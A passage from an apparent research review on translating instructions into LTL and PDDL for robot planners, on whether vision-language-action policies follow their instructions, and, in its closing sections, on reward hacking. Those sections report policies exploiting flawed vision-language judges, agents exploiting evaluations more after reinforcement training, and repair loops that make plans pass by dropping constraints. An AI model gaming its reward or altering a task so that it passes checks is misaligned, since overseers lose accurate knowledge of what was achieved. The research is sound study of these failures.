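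GinSign makes the choice in two stages. A small language model first picks the predicate. Since "deliver" takes an item and a location, the system then offers the model only items for the first blank and only locations for the second. The candidates are part of the model's input, so in principle a new building needs only a new list, and the model can stay the same. But the model did worse with unfamiliar names. When English and colleagues kept some warehouse objects out of training, the F1 score for choosing among those objects was 67%, compared with 94% in the main test. They also used only one benchmark, because they found no other that tied its sentences to a concrete vocabulary.

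### Engineering requirements are much harder

Commands to robots tend to be short, while requirements for aircraft or medical devices nest conditions inside one another. *NeuroNL2LTL*, from May 2026, uses 218,871 pairs of requirements and formulas from 13 such fields, with formulas up to 22 levels deep. Every requirement comes with definitions of its symbols, such as p meaning that a car has detected a lane departure. An output is correct only if it is logically equivalent to the reference formula.

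The paper's own system was correct 27.8% of the time. The best general-purpose model in the test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five worked examples in its prompt, reached 15.4%. Lang2LTL, which was designed for robot navigation, reached 2.1%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the models compared with it, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how a current model would handle the same requirements. A rerun with 2026 models would be more useful than the original comparison. The closest evidence on newer models is about PDDL rather than nested requirements.

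The 27.8% may also be somewhat harsh, since only one meaning per requirement counts as correct. Menghi's two experts often chose different patterns even for requirements that both considered clear.

Part of the system's advantage came from adding another language. Its model writes stilted English, such as "always, if p, then eventually q", and a program converts this into LTL without changing its meaning. When the researchers had the model write LTL directly, accuracy fell to 16.7%. They also trained the model by reinforcement learning, with rewards for formulas that parse and are neither contradictory nor trivially true. Without this training, accuracy was 18.2%. The gain is a little surprising, because the reward is computed without comparing the formula with the requirement.

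The same checks, run on every finished formula, miss most mistakes. Of the incorrect outputs, 8.7% failed to parse, 12.3% were self-contradictory and 7.4% were true of every possible run. The other 71.6% passed the checks but expressed the wrong requirement.

The researchers sorted 100 of these undetected mistakes by hand. In 41, an operator applied to the wrong part of the formula. In 28, the model confused related operators, such as "until" and "weak until". In 26, it used the wrong symbols or failed to use their definitions. The main problem here was therefore structure, whereas on GinSign's simpler sentences structure was nearly solved and the main problem was names.

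The first kind of mistake is easy to miss when reading a formula. Compare these two:

- ¬kitchen U living_room
- ¬(kitchen U living_room)

The first formula requires the agent to stay out of the kitchen until it reaches the living room. The second rules out only being in the kitchen continuously from the start until then. On the loop map, the agent starts outside the kitchen, so the 4-step route through the kitchen satisfies the second formula.

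### A translator that asks for help

If no automatic check can detect a wrong formula, a system might at least flag uncertain translations. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a translator that writes a formula one symbol at a time and requests help when its answers vary too much.

At each step, the system sends GPT-4o the instruction and the formula so far, and asks ten times for the next symbol. It discards malformed answers, merges synonyms such as "vehicle" and "car", and calculates each answer's share of those that remain. Answers whose share reaches a threshold go on a shortlist. If the shortlist has one answer, the system uses it. If it has several, the system asks a second model, DeepSeek-V3, the same question and keeps only the answers on both models' shortlists. If several still remain, a person chooses one. If none of them is right, the person stops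 the translation, which counts as a failure.

For the kitchen instruction, suppose the formula so far is "◇living_room ∧" and the threshold is 0.3. GPT-4o outputs "always" six times out of ten and "not", which would begin ¬kitchen U living_room, four times, so both stay on the shortlist. If DeepSeek-V3's outputs are also split, the person has to choose, and their choice determines which reading of "avoid" applies. But if GPT-4o had output "always" nine times out of ten, the system would have continued without the person's input, even if the person meant the other reading.

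#### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold comes from a method called conformal prediction. The researchers take 200 instructions whose correct formulas they know. For each instruction, they find the correct symbol that the models were least sure of, and record the lowest share that either model gave it. They then sort the 200 numbers. For a target of 95%, they set the threshold so that at least 191 of the 200 instructions reach it, since

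⌈(200 + 1) × 0.95⌉ = 191

where the brackets mean rounding up. If a new instruction comes from the same source as the 200, it is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. The probability that all its correct symbols reach the threshold is therefore at least 191/201, or just over 95%. When they do, the correct symbol is on every shortlist, so either the system uses it automatically or the person can pick it.

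The guarantee depends on that person picking the right option and on new instructions resembling the calibration set. It is also an average, so a translator could meet a 95% target overall and still do badly on the small share of instructions that contain "avoid". A translation counts as correct if it matches what the people who prepared the calibration formulas thought the instruction meant. Sundarsingh and colleagues point out that accuracy may suffer if the eventual user reads ambiguous instructions differently.

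On familiar delivery tasks with a target of 99%, 99.24% of the formulas were correct, and a person had to help with only 4% of instructions. Without the second model, a person had to help with 36.5%. The researchers then switched to unfamiliar tasks, such as relaying messages and answering visitors' questions, but kept the old calibration set. With the same 99% target, accuracy fell to 84.5%. The system asked a person about 6% of these instructions, so requests for help increased much less than errors did.

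Without any help, the translator got 87.4% of 182 instructions right. CMAS, a system in which a language model writes the robot's plan directly, got 88%, or about one more instruction. This comparison assumes that an LTL planner would turn every correct formula into a correct plan. The translator's advantage came from asking for help, which isn't specific to LTL, because other researchers have applied conformal prediction to direct planners too.

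### Does translating first beat planning directly?

That near-tie came from one set of fairly simple tasks. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader comparison on a benchmark called CoPE. The benchmark uses two familiar planning tasks, rearranging stacks of blocks and finding a coin in a house, and adds a one-sentence constraint to each problem, such as "Do not stack block1 on top of block2." A language model either writes the plan itself or, as a formalizer, translates the problem for a separate solver. Either way, a validator runs the plan under the correct rules, including the added constraint.

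The table gives success rates in percent for two of the seven models, first without the added sentence and then with it. For PDDL, the model wrote the files without the constraint and then edited them to include it.

| Test | Gemini 3 Flash, direct | Gemini 3 Flash, PDDL | DeepSeek-R1, direct | DeepSeek-R1, PDDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, 2 to 15 per problem | 98 → 59 | 97 → 74 | 91 → 54 | 75 → 42 |
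| Coin in a house | 93 → 57 | 88 → 57 | 89 → 49 | 62 → 39 |
| Blocks, 50 per problem | 97 → 42 | 71 → 43 | 44 → 31 | 41 → 19 |
| Blocks, with nonsense names | 88 → 25 | 100 → 55 | 24 → 15 | 82 → 23 |

The added sentence often cut the success rate by about half. Direct planning did better overall on the two ordinary tests, both with and without that sentence. The exception was Gemini 3 Flash, which did better with PDDL on the constrained block problems. It scored 74% there with PDDL and 76% when it could also correct errors that the planner reported, compared with 59% when it planned directly.

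Unfamiliar words hurt formalizers less than direct planners. When the researchers replaced "block", "stack" and the other terms with nonsense, DeepSeek-R1's success at direct planning fell from 91% to 24%, while its PDDL score barely dropped. Block-stacking is a decades-old test that is certainly in language models' training data, so part of their skill at it may be memory, whereas a planner works the same way whatever the predicates are called.

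For most models, scores also fell less with formalizers than with direct planners when the problems grew to 50 blocks. The exceptions were Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode, whose PDDL scores fell further than their direct-planning scores. Adding constraints removed most of the formalizers' advantage on both harder tests, although Gemini 3 Flash still scored more than twice as high with PDDL as with direct planning on the test with nonsense names.

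A constraint is awkward to express in PDDL because it usually affects several parts of the files. To forbid stacking block1 on block2, the researchers' solution defines a new kind of fact, adds a condition to the stacking action and lists the forbidden pair in the initial state. If the model leaves out any of these, the planner may ignore the constraint. CoPE also gives the model only the names and parameters of the actions, so the model has to write all their preconditions and effects.

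LTL did no better, though it might seem better suited to constraints. On the coin task, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 97% to 36% when it translated into LTL, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 100% to 44%. The kitchen constraint would probably have been easy, since the prompt gives the formula for never entering a room as an example. Other constraints, such as moving only south or west, require a separate rule for every room in the house.

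### The 2026 studies of PDDL

Three studies from 2026 are more favourable to formalizers. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (June 2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write PDDL problem files. Before training, 76% of its files parsed, but a planner could solve only about 10% of those. After training, 86% parsed, and a planner could solve 80% of those.

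They then compared their complete system, which can also repair a file after the planner rejects it, with much larger models that planned directly.

| Planner | Deliveries | Flights | Blocks with nonsense names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, direct | 42.3% | 64.2% | 6.2% |
| Claude 4.6, direct | 56.1% | 97.9% | 60.5% |
| GLM-5, direct | 23.2% | 75.8% | 82.0% |
| Small trained model with a planner | 78.0% | 99.0% | 87.3% |

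The paper warns that the comparison is not like-for-like, because a planner does the search for the small model, while the other models have to do it themselves. Giving GPT-5.2 the same planner would have been a more useful test of translation. The paper also defines planner success as the share of parseable files that the planner can solve. If the table uses that definition, a solvable file with the wrong goal counts as a success for the small model, whereas an executed plan has to reach the real goal. This probably matters little for deliveries, since about 82% of the system's outcomes agreed with those for the reference files.

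The second study, by Jiang and colleagues (a different group), covers higher-order formalizers, where the model writes a Python program that generates the PDDL. Before testing that method, they compared direct planning with ordinary formalizing on up to 100 blocks. By 30 blocks, every direct planner they tested had fallen to 20% or lower. Gemini 3 Flash, used as a formalizer, stayed at 100% up to 100 blocks. Qwen2.5-Coder, an older and weaker model, fell to 30% at 100 blocks but recovered to 100% when it translated one sentence at a time.

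These scores depend partly on the marking method. The planner was too slow on large problems, so the researchers compared the generated file with the reference and counted a perfect match as a correct plan. This tests translation fairly, but a robot using the same planner on these problems would have had no plan to follow, even with a correct file.

The next tests used short descriptions of large problems, such as the earlier sentence about 10,000 blocks. Direct planning almost never worked on these problems, and the higher-order method did better than ordinary formalizing in nearly all of the four domains, especially on the larger problems. On large problems in two of the domains, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used between 1.5 and nearly 4 times as many reasoning tokens when it wrote the PDDL itself as it did with the higher-order method.

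The third study, from September, gives the best picture of how well 2026 models translate. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on several kinds of planning problem. On three classical domains where a program could check whether two files had the same meaning, 93–100% of GPT-5.5's files and all of Opus 4.7's were equivalent to the reference. The descriptions the models translated were fairly formal and complete, much closer to PDDL than most requests to a household robot would be.

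#### Why the results differ

The four studies gave their models different jobs and marked them in different ways.

| Study | Does the model write the action rules? | Added constraint? | What counts as success for a formalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in half the tests | The plan works under the correct rules |
| Jiang and colleagues, small trained model | No | No | The planner can solve the file |
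| Jiang and colleagues, higher-order method | No | No | A working plan, or a file that matches the reference |
| Rosa and colleagues | No | No | Automatic checks accept the file; separately, it matches the reference |

The three 2026 studies gave the model a correct domain file. In the kitchen example, someone would already have defined `move` and `visited`, and the model would only have to describe the map and the goal. The studies' task descriptions also stated everything in a regular form, often because a program had generated the English from the PDDL. CoPE, by contrast, required the model to write the rules and then alter them for an unusual request. Setting up a robot with a fixed set of skills is closer to the 2026 studies, until a user adds a rule that the domain file doesn't cover.

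CoPE and the higher-order study share authors, but their results for direct planning disagree in a way that is harder to explain. CoPE reports 97% success for Gemini 3 Flash with 50 blocks, while the higher-order study reports 20% or less for the same model with 30 blocks. Differences in the problems or the model's settings might explain the gap, but until someone finds the reason, neither number is a reliable measure of how well direct planning works on large problems.

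### Why a solvable problem may be the wrong one

Rosa and colleagues also tested problems in PDDL 2.1, a version with durations and numerical quantities. Their system accepts a file only if it parses, fits the domain file, has a plan that a validator confirms, and passes a language model's comparison with the English. The system accepted 93–100% of the files from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but only 7–25% matched the reference.

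Many of the others may still have been adequate. The match compares every object, initial fact, goal and quantity to minimise, and ignores only differences in object names, so a translation can fail because of one harmless extra fact. But leaving out a quantity to minimise can be serious. If someone asks for the quickest route and the file doesn't mention time, the planner can return a slow route that passes every formal check.

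As with LLM+P, the planner's guarantee applies only to the file. Requiring a solution also favours files with too few conditions. Deleting `(not (visited kitchen))` can never make a solvable problem unsolvable, but it can easily make an unsolvable one solvable.

Suppose that, on the map with the door, the door is locked and the top corridor is blocked, so a faithful file has no solution. A system that must return a plan will send the file back to the model for repair instead of telling the person that no plan exists. The model can make the file solvable by dropping the kitchen condition or by adding a `connected` fact for two cells with a wall between them. Jiang and colleagues describe a useful repair in a delivery problem, where the model had left out a road and restored it after the planner failed. The same repair would have made the file inaccurate if the road had never existed.

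Repair sometimes made files less faithful in Rosa's experiments. With GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model, repair lowered the share of files that matched the reference from 67% to 57% on deliveries and two similar domains. With GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, repair changed the match rate by no more than about three percentage points in any test.

The language model that compares the file with the English instruction is meant to catch such changes, since it is the only check that uses the instruction. It isn't reliable enough yet. When the researchers judged 24 outputs by hand, their judgments agreed with the model's on 13. Of the 12 files the model had accepted, 3 did not match the description.

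CoPE uses a stronger check by testing the plan in the real problem, but a bad translation can still pass by luck, as in the earlier example of the locked kitchen. Huang and colleagues looked for such cases in 20 samples and found none, but 20 samples could easily miss a problem that affects one file in thirty. Rosa and colleagues suggest comparing sets of plans to see whether those that solve the generated problem also solve the reference problem, and vice versa. This would expose the missing kitchen condition if any of the plans went through the kitchen. The comparison needs a reference file, so it works on a benchmark but not when a person gives a robot a new instruction.

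## Whether the instruction controls what a directly trained policy does

Researchers can compare an instruction's translation into a formal language with a benchmark's reference translation. A policy trained directly on instructions produces no translation, so they have to infer from its behaviour whether it used the instruction. The usual test is to change the instruction, keep the scene the same, and see whether the robot acts differently.

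For example, if every demonstration on the original loop took the detour, a robot that still sets off north when someone sends it to the kitchen is ignoring the instruction. The text-game study described earlier used a version of this test by deleting the agent's instructions, and the agent's scores hardly changed.

### Why a high success rate is weak evidence

Most of these experiments use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. As Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), LIBERO's standard test repeats the training tasks with the same instructions, objects and goals, and changes the objects' starting positions only slightly. In most of its scenes the robot has only one task to learn, so a policy can recognise the scene, repeat the matching motion and score above 90% without using the instruction.

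The most a policy can gain from the instruction is I(A; L | O), the quantity from the earlier account of training. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, add an upper limit:

I(A; L | O) ≤ H(L | O)

H(L | O) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. It is zero if a scene always comes with the same instruction, and about 3.3 bits if ten tasks are equally likely.

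To see how much this matters, they trained a VLA without any instructions. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 47.8% for the version trained with instructions. The second and third columns below give their results on LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

| LIBERO group | Trained with instructions | Trained without | π0.5, with instructions | π0.5, instructions removed at test |
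|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% | 98.8% | 68.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 56.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% | 92.4% | 71.6% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% | 98.0% | 10.2% |

In the Goal group, ten tasks share one scene, and 9.8% is about what a policy would score by picking one of the ten at random.

A model that succeeds without ever seeing instructions shows that the benchmark doesn't require them, but a model trained with instructions might still depend on them. The last two columns come from *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which trained models normally and deleted the instructions only at test time. Averaged over the four groups, success fell from 97% to 69% for OpenVLA-OFT (a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA), from 97% to 52% for π0.5, and from 94% to 19% for π0. So these models relied on the instructions to very different degrees, though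 part of each drop may come from the empty instruction itself, which the models had never seen in training.

*LIBERO-PRO* gives a more striking example, though it illustrates only one task. The instruction was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When Zhou and colleagues replaced it with random letters, the arm made nearly the same movement. The arm also reached for the bottle's usual place after they removed the bottle.

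Rewording can also mislead in the opposite direction. A policy that ignores the instruction is unaffected by rewording, so robustness to paraphrase is a good sign only when success depends on the instruction. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change, and rewording the instruction reduced success less than almost any other. OpenVLA-OFT fell only from 97% to 82%, but on the Object group it did about as well with a blank instruction. Yin and Zhang tested rewording on the Goal tasks, where the scene doesn't reveal which task to do. Success fell from 93% to 74% for π0.5 and from 98% to 47% for a smaller model, VLA-Adapter.

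### Asking for something else in a familiar scene

A better test is to request a different task that the robot could carry out in the same scene. Fei and colleagues changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce" when both were on the table. Success on such swaps dropped nearly to zero, and the robot still tended to go for the original object.

LIBERO-CF, a benchmark by Fang and colleagues, gives robots 50 new instructions in LIBERO scenes. A robot can fail at one of these without ignoring the instruction, for example because it is bad at grasping tomato sauce. Fang and colleagues therefore also counted how often the robot carried out the old task instead.

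| Model | Did the task it was given | Did the scene's training task instead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

On one set of these tasks, the researchers then removed the object used in the training task. Average success rose from 20% to 40% with the same instructions. So in many of the earlier failures, the robot had the skill it needed but was distracted by the familiar object.

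*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) breaks down the failures by which part of the instruction changed. π0.5 succeeded on 93.8% of the original LIBERO tasks and 21.4% of 59 new ones in the same scenes. Its success rate was 29% when the object changed, but it failed all 260 attempts when only the destination changed, for example from the plate to the stove. A related model, π0-FAST, succeeded on 2.7% of the new tasks.

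### When the training scenes allow many tasks

All of these models had learned from scenes that mostly had one task each, so perhaps they ignored the instructions because the scene was usually enough to identify the task. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) removes this possible cause by using 75 training tasks that share six starting arrangements, four of which allow 16 tasks each. The average uncertainty about the task, given the scene, is 3.8 bits, compared with 0.9 bits for LIBERO.

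They fine-tuned nine models on this data: π0, π0.5, GR00T N1.6, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA, ACoT-VLA, LingBot-VLA and two models that also predict future video, Motus and Fast-WAM. Their intent score measures whether the robot goes for the right object, place or waypoint, even if it then fumbles. These are the scores for π0.5, which had the highest average:

| The instruction depends on | Familiar test | Objects swap places | Familiar words in new combinations | Both changes |
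|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 99.1% | 45.5% | 58.0% | 44.9% |
| Colour, size, shape and action | 100% | 77.5% | 32.4% | 34.2% |
| Waypoints and final orientation | 85.0% | 66.9% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Order, "not" and "if" | 84.1% | 34.0% | 33.6% | 22.9% |

π0 fell from 98.2% to zero on spatial relations when the objects swapped places.

These models did use their instructions. With an empty one, π0.5's score on the familiar spatial test dropped from 99% to 16%. The results are consistent with the policy learning each sentence as a label for one remembered movement. Such a policy can follow "the cup on the left" with the original cup but fails when a different cup is on the left. Learning "avoid the kitchen" as "go north", as in the earlier example, is the same kind of mistake.

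The instructions in the third row of the table are the most similar to the kitchen instruction, because they include points that the robot must pass on the way. When these instructions used new combinations of familiar words, no model completed more than 2% of the tasks. In a small trial on a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts at instructions from its training and in 6 of 40 at new instructions about the same objects, although the two sets were not matched for difficulty.

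### Instructions about how to do the task

In October 2026, Park and colleagues tested instructions that change how a robot should do a task but not the task itself. They collected failed runs from a simulated robot arm and had a vision-language model write a correction for each, such as moving further left before grasping. They then repeated each run from the same starting point in three ways.

| Models | New attempt, no advice | Correct advice | Reversed advice |
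|---|---|---|---|
| π0, InternVLA-M1 and QwenGR00T | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| InstructVLA and LangForce | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

Each figure is the share of failures that became successes. The runs with advice reused the random seed that had already failed, so they were at a disadvantage against a new attempt. The comparison between correct and reversed advice doesn't have this problem, and no single model did clearly better with correct advice. The second row is less encouraging than it might be, because developers designed both of its models to follow instructions more closely.

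Park and colleagues suspected that the cause was attaching one sentence to a whole recording. To test this, they added a sentence describing how the robot moves in each segment and retrained all five models. They compared the robot's movements under opposite instructions, such as "left" and "right". Models retrained with the new sentences moved the robot in the requested direction about 84% of the time (chance is 50%), compared with about 53% for models retrained without them.

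The improvement did not extend to instructions about routes. In one new test, a transparent barrier blocks one side of a carrot, and only the instruction specifies which side is open. The retrained models picked up the carrot and put it in place in 21% of runs, but in all of those runs the gripper passed over the barrier. The kitchen instruction poses the same difficulty, since a camera can show the robot where the kitchen is but not that someone has forbidden it.

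### How much better data and training help

Supporters of VLAs can reply that these results come from narrow data, often from fine-tuning on a few dozen tasks. Yin and Zhang provide good evidence for part of this. They gave a modified π0.5 instructions for the wrong task in LIBERO's shared Goal scene, and its success at the original task fell from 75.6% to 2.9%. Its instructions controlled what the model did when training had required it to tell ten tasks apart by their instructions.

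Fang and colleagues also found that a model can retain useful knowledge after narrow training. On a real arm, π0.5 picked up a cube and a basketball in about half of its attempts, although neither had appeared in its fine-tuning data. In four of its five failures with the cube, it did something other than the instructed task.

Researchers have measured several remedies:

| Change | What the test measured | Without it | With it |
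|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual guidance | π0.5's success on LIBERO-CF | 13.2% | 21.7% |
| Two demonstrations of each neglected task | π0.5's success on four real-arm tasks | 3 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| Five wordings per task instead of one | π0.5's intent score after objects swap places | 72.8% | 79.0% |
| LangForce's training objective | Success on four SimplerEnv tasks | 55.2% | 66.5% |

Counterfactual guidance changes the robot's actions without retraining the original policy. At each step, the system calculates one action with the instruction and another from the images alone, and exaggerates the difference:

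a = a_images + ω (a_instruction − a_images)

Suppose the images alone suggest moving one unit east, written (1, 0), and adding "avoid the kitchen" changes this to (0.6, 0.4), which is still mostly east. With ω = 1.5, the setting for π0.5, the result is (0.4, 0.6), which is mostly north. If adding the instruction doesn't change the policy's action, the difference between the two actions is zero and guidance can't help. Too large an ω makes the arm move clumsily.

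The best version uses a second network trained only on images, and it cut the rate at which π0.5 did the old task from 61% to 36%. That is still higher than its success rate on the new task. Guo and colleagues tried a related form of guidance on a group of 16 tasks, and it lowered π0.5's intent score on familiar tests from 94% to 56%. They suggest that when a scene allows many tasks, an action chosen without the instruction is little more than a guess, so the difference between it and the action chosen with the instruction is mostly noise.

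LangForce changes the training objective instead. It rewards the model when the planned action makes the instruction easier to predict than the scene alone does. The table shows a real gain, but SimplerEnv measures ordinary success without swapping the instruction, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from following the words. On RoboFollow, LangForce scored 6.3% after objects swapped places, the same as the model it was built on, and 0% when the wording changed too.

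More data is the most natural remedy, but the amount and mix matter. Hou and Zhao raised π0.5's success on a single new task from 4% to 90% by training on that task. Training on five new tasks and one old one raised success on the five new tasks from 0% to 28%. When they trained on sixteen new tasks alone, success on those sixteen fell from 26% to 6%. They ran all the training on one consumer graphics card, so the decline is weak evidence of what a company could achieve with far more computing power.

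A better vision-language model was not enough either. Guo and colleagues asked 20 questions about the objects in their scenes. The network inside the fine-tuned π0.5 answered 3 correctly, while the newer Qwen3-VL answered 19. But a policy built on Qwen3-VL scored only 6.3% when objects swapped places.

### Larger models

The largest models have much more varied training, and their developers report better results. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on instructions that contradicted its training data. The data showed robots putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and they asked for the reverse. They also asked it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, though the data showed only the opposite. π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6 on both tasks, but on the second it needed generated pictures of the next desired scene as well as the words.

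*GE-Act 2.0* (2026) describes a model, trained on up to 30,000 hours of data, that predicts future images and then the actions that lead to them. Its developers ran 295 trials on a real robot, without fine-tuning, in scenes with several possible targets. The robot touched the correct object or container, and no other, in 83% of trials. The figure was at least 90% when the instruction identified the target by object type, colour, simple position or shape. It fell to 13% for picking things up and 27% for placing them when the instruction used phrases such as "second from the left".

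Such phrases made up only 0.13% of the training instructions, which probably explains part of the weakness. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because shape words were also rare, at 0.67%, and caused little trouble. Earlier versions of the model often kept moving towards the first object after someone changed the instruction. The final version switched targets in the developers' demonstrations, but the developers give no success rate for switching.

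These results make it hard to argue that VLAs in general ignore language. But they come from the developers' own tests, which concern which object to move and where to put it. These tests don't include instructions to avoid an area along the way, the type of instruction with the worst results in the independent tests.

### A fault that leaves no wrong formula

If a translator drops the second half of the kitchen instruction, a reader can see the omission by comparing ◇living_room with the original sentence. A VLA that ignores the same words produces no formula to check, and its behaviour may still look correct. For example, a robot that always takes the detour appears to follow the instruction, and the error becomes visible only when someone sends it to the kitchen.

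Looking inside the network is not a reliable substitute for reading a formula. In about half of the runs where π0.5's vision-language network answered a question about the scene correctly, the robot still did the wrong thing. Yin and Zhang similarly found that when a reworded instruction made VLA-Adapter fail, its internal signals usually still identified the right task. Replacing one of those signals with the version produced by the standard wording raised success from 60% to 96%. An engineer who found the right task inside the network could therefore wrongly conclude that the robot would carry it out.

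Before they hand over a robot, engineers can still look for the fault by giving the robot different instructions from the same starting point. But they have to run the robot or a simulator for every instruction they check.

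## What happens when an agent pursues a slightly wrong goal

An agent can fail when its planner or learner strongly optimizes a goal that is close to what the person meant but not the same. This differs from the failure of a robot that ignores its instructions, where the goal has too little influence on what the robot does.

When an agent pursues a slightly wrong reward, researchers call the result reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines it as getting a high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the intended task. Specification gaming is a closely related but broader term for satisfying the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. An agent can also game a formal goal, even though there is no reward to hack.

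### Why harder optimisation makes small errors matter

Suppose a building has 1,000 map cells outside the living room, and the robot's detector independently mislabels each of them *living_room* with probability 0.001. A robot that stops in one of these cells at random has a 0.1% chance of being in a mislabelled one. A planner instead searches the whole map for the nearest cell with the label. The chance that at least one cell is mislabelled is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and the planner sends the robot to a mislabelled cell whenever one is closer than the real living room. The detector is equally accurate in both cases, but because the planner searches for the label, a single error anywhere on the map can misdirect it.

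Learned rewards have the same weakness. Fluri, Lang and Abate (2024), in *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, show that a reward model can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy with large regret, meaning one that performs far worse than the best possible policy. This happens mainly because training moves the policy towards situations that were rare in the data. They also prove that a sufficiently low expected error prevents large regret.

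There is some evidence from language models that more optimisation brings more exploits. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, cites a test of tool-using agents in which the exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning. The review calls this suggestive evidence about one family of models.

### Rewards that experts tuned by hand

Eureka cites *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) for its survey on trial-and-error reward design, which covered only 24 people. The researchers also watched 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, mostly graduate students, design a reward.

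The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was supposed to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it became thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. Participants had to choose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Of the participants, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was not the intended one in at least one layout. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards worked, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners. One participant's reward gave 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty and 1 for being neither. With the food far away, the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water. In the smaller grid, the longest walk takes 9 steps, and the agent has only a 39% chance of finishing it before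 it gets thirsty again.

The usual cause was that participants ranked the four conditions from worst to best and assigned rewards to match. Most (83%) did this at some point, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. An agent that collects a fairly good reward 200 times may accumulate more than one that collects the best reward only briefly.

Many participants also fitted their rewards to one learning algorithm. Among the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that, with at least one standard algorithm, did much better than their final choice. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them did the task, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated. The kitchen penalty depended on the discount factor in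 the same way.

The study used only one task, and each session lasted an hour. But the participants knew the goal exactly, could watch their agents train, and had to choose only four numbers.

### Judges that reward the wrong drawer

When a vision-language model scores the robot, nobody has to set the reward values by hand, but the model may not recognise what the instruction refers to. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using two such models, Robometer and RoboReward-8B (the larger of Lee and Wagenmaker's models). For comparison, they also trained it on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete.

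| Reward used for training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer further |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% |

Robometer scores a successful run above one that opens the wrong drawer only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. An ordinary test hides this weakness because most failures are runs in which the robot achieves little, so Robometer scores a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. An engineer who looked only at the success rate would also think that training with Robometer had worked.

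The mathematics explains why both outcomes grew. Suppose training maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original policy. The best new policy then changes the share of each kind of run c according to

new share of c ∝ old share of c × average of e^(r/β) over runs of kind c

where r is the run's score. A smaller β means stronger optimisation. Robometer's average scores were 0.64 for the right drawer and 0.61 for the wrong one, which leaves about 0.18 for the other failures. If every run scored its group's average and β were 1/3, the right drawer's share would rise from 17% to 36% and the wrong drawer's from 14% to 27%. The judge doesn't have to prefer the wrong drawer. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average score is above that of the runs it can replace.

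If the highest scores go to the wrong outcome, strong optimisation also makes successes rarer. Luo and colleagues saw this in two training runs with a restricted type of policy. They also tested the policies in the table's first, second and fourth rows on a real robot arm. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

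Robots that start from random movements can do even worse. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots on 40 tasks with a judge's score as the only reward. With GPT-5 (a 2025 model) as the judge, the robot reached 50% success on only 7 tasks. In many of the others, the judge reported high success while true success stayed near zero. The researchers reviewed failures by hand and attributed 42% of GPT-5's to seeing success that the images contradicted, such as mistaking a gripper near an object for a grasp.

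Schroeder and colleagues' own judge, SOLE-R1, reached 50% on 24 tasks, and only 9% of its failures were of this kind. More often, it gave the robot too little reward to learn from, which is a safer way to fail. It became easier to exploit when they removed realistic failed attempts from its training data.

Such mistakes can arise when a model rewards a robot for a task it hasn't completed. Lee and Wagenmaker found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it was supposed to place the toy. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a nut-assembly policy collected more and more reward from a vision-language model's false positives but never completed the task.

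### A rule that never applies

"If the door opens, ring the bell" becomes

□(door_open → ◇bell)

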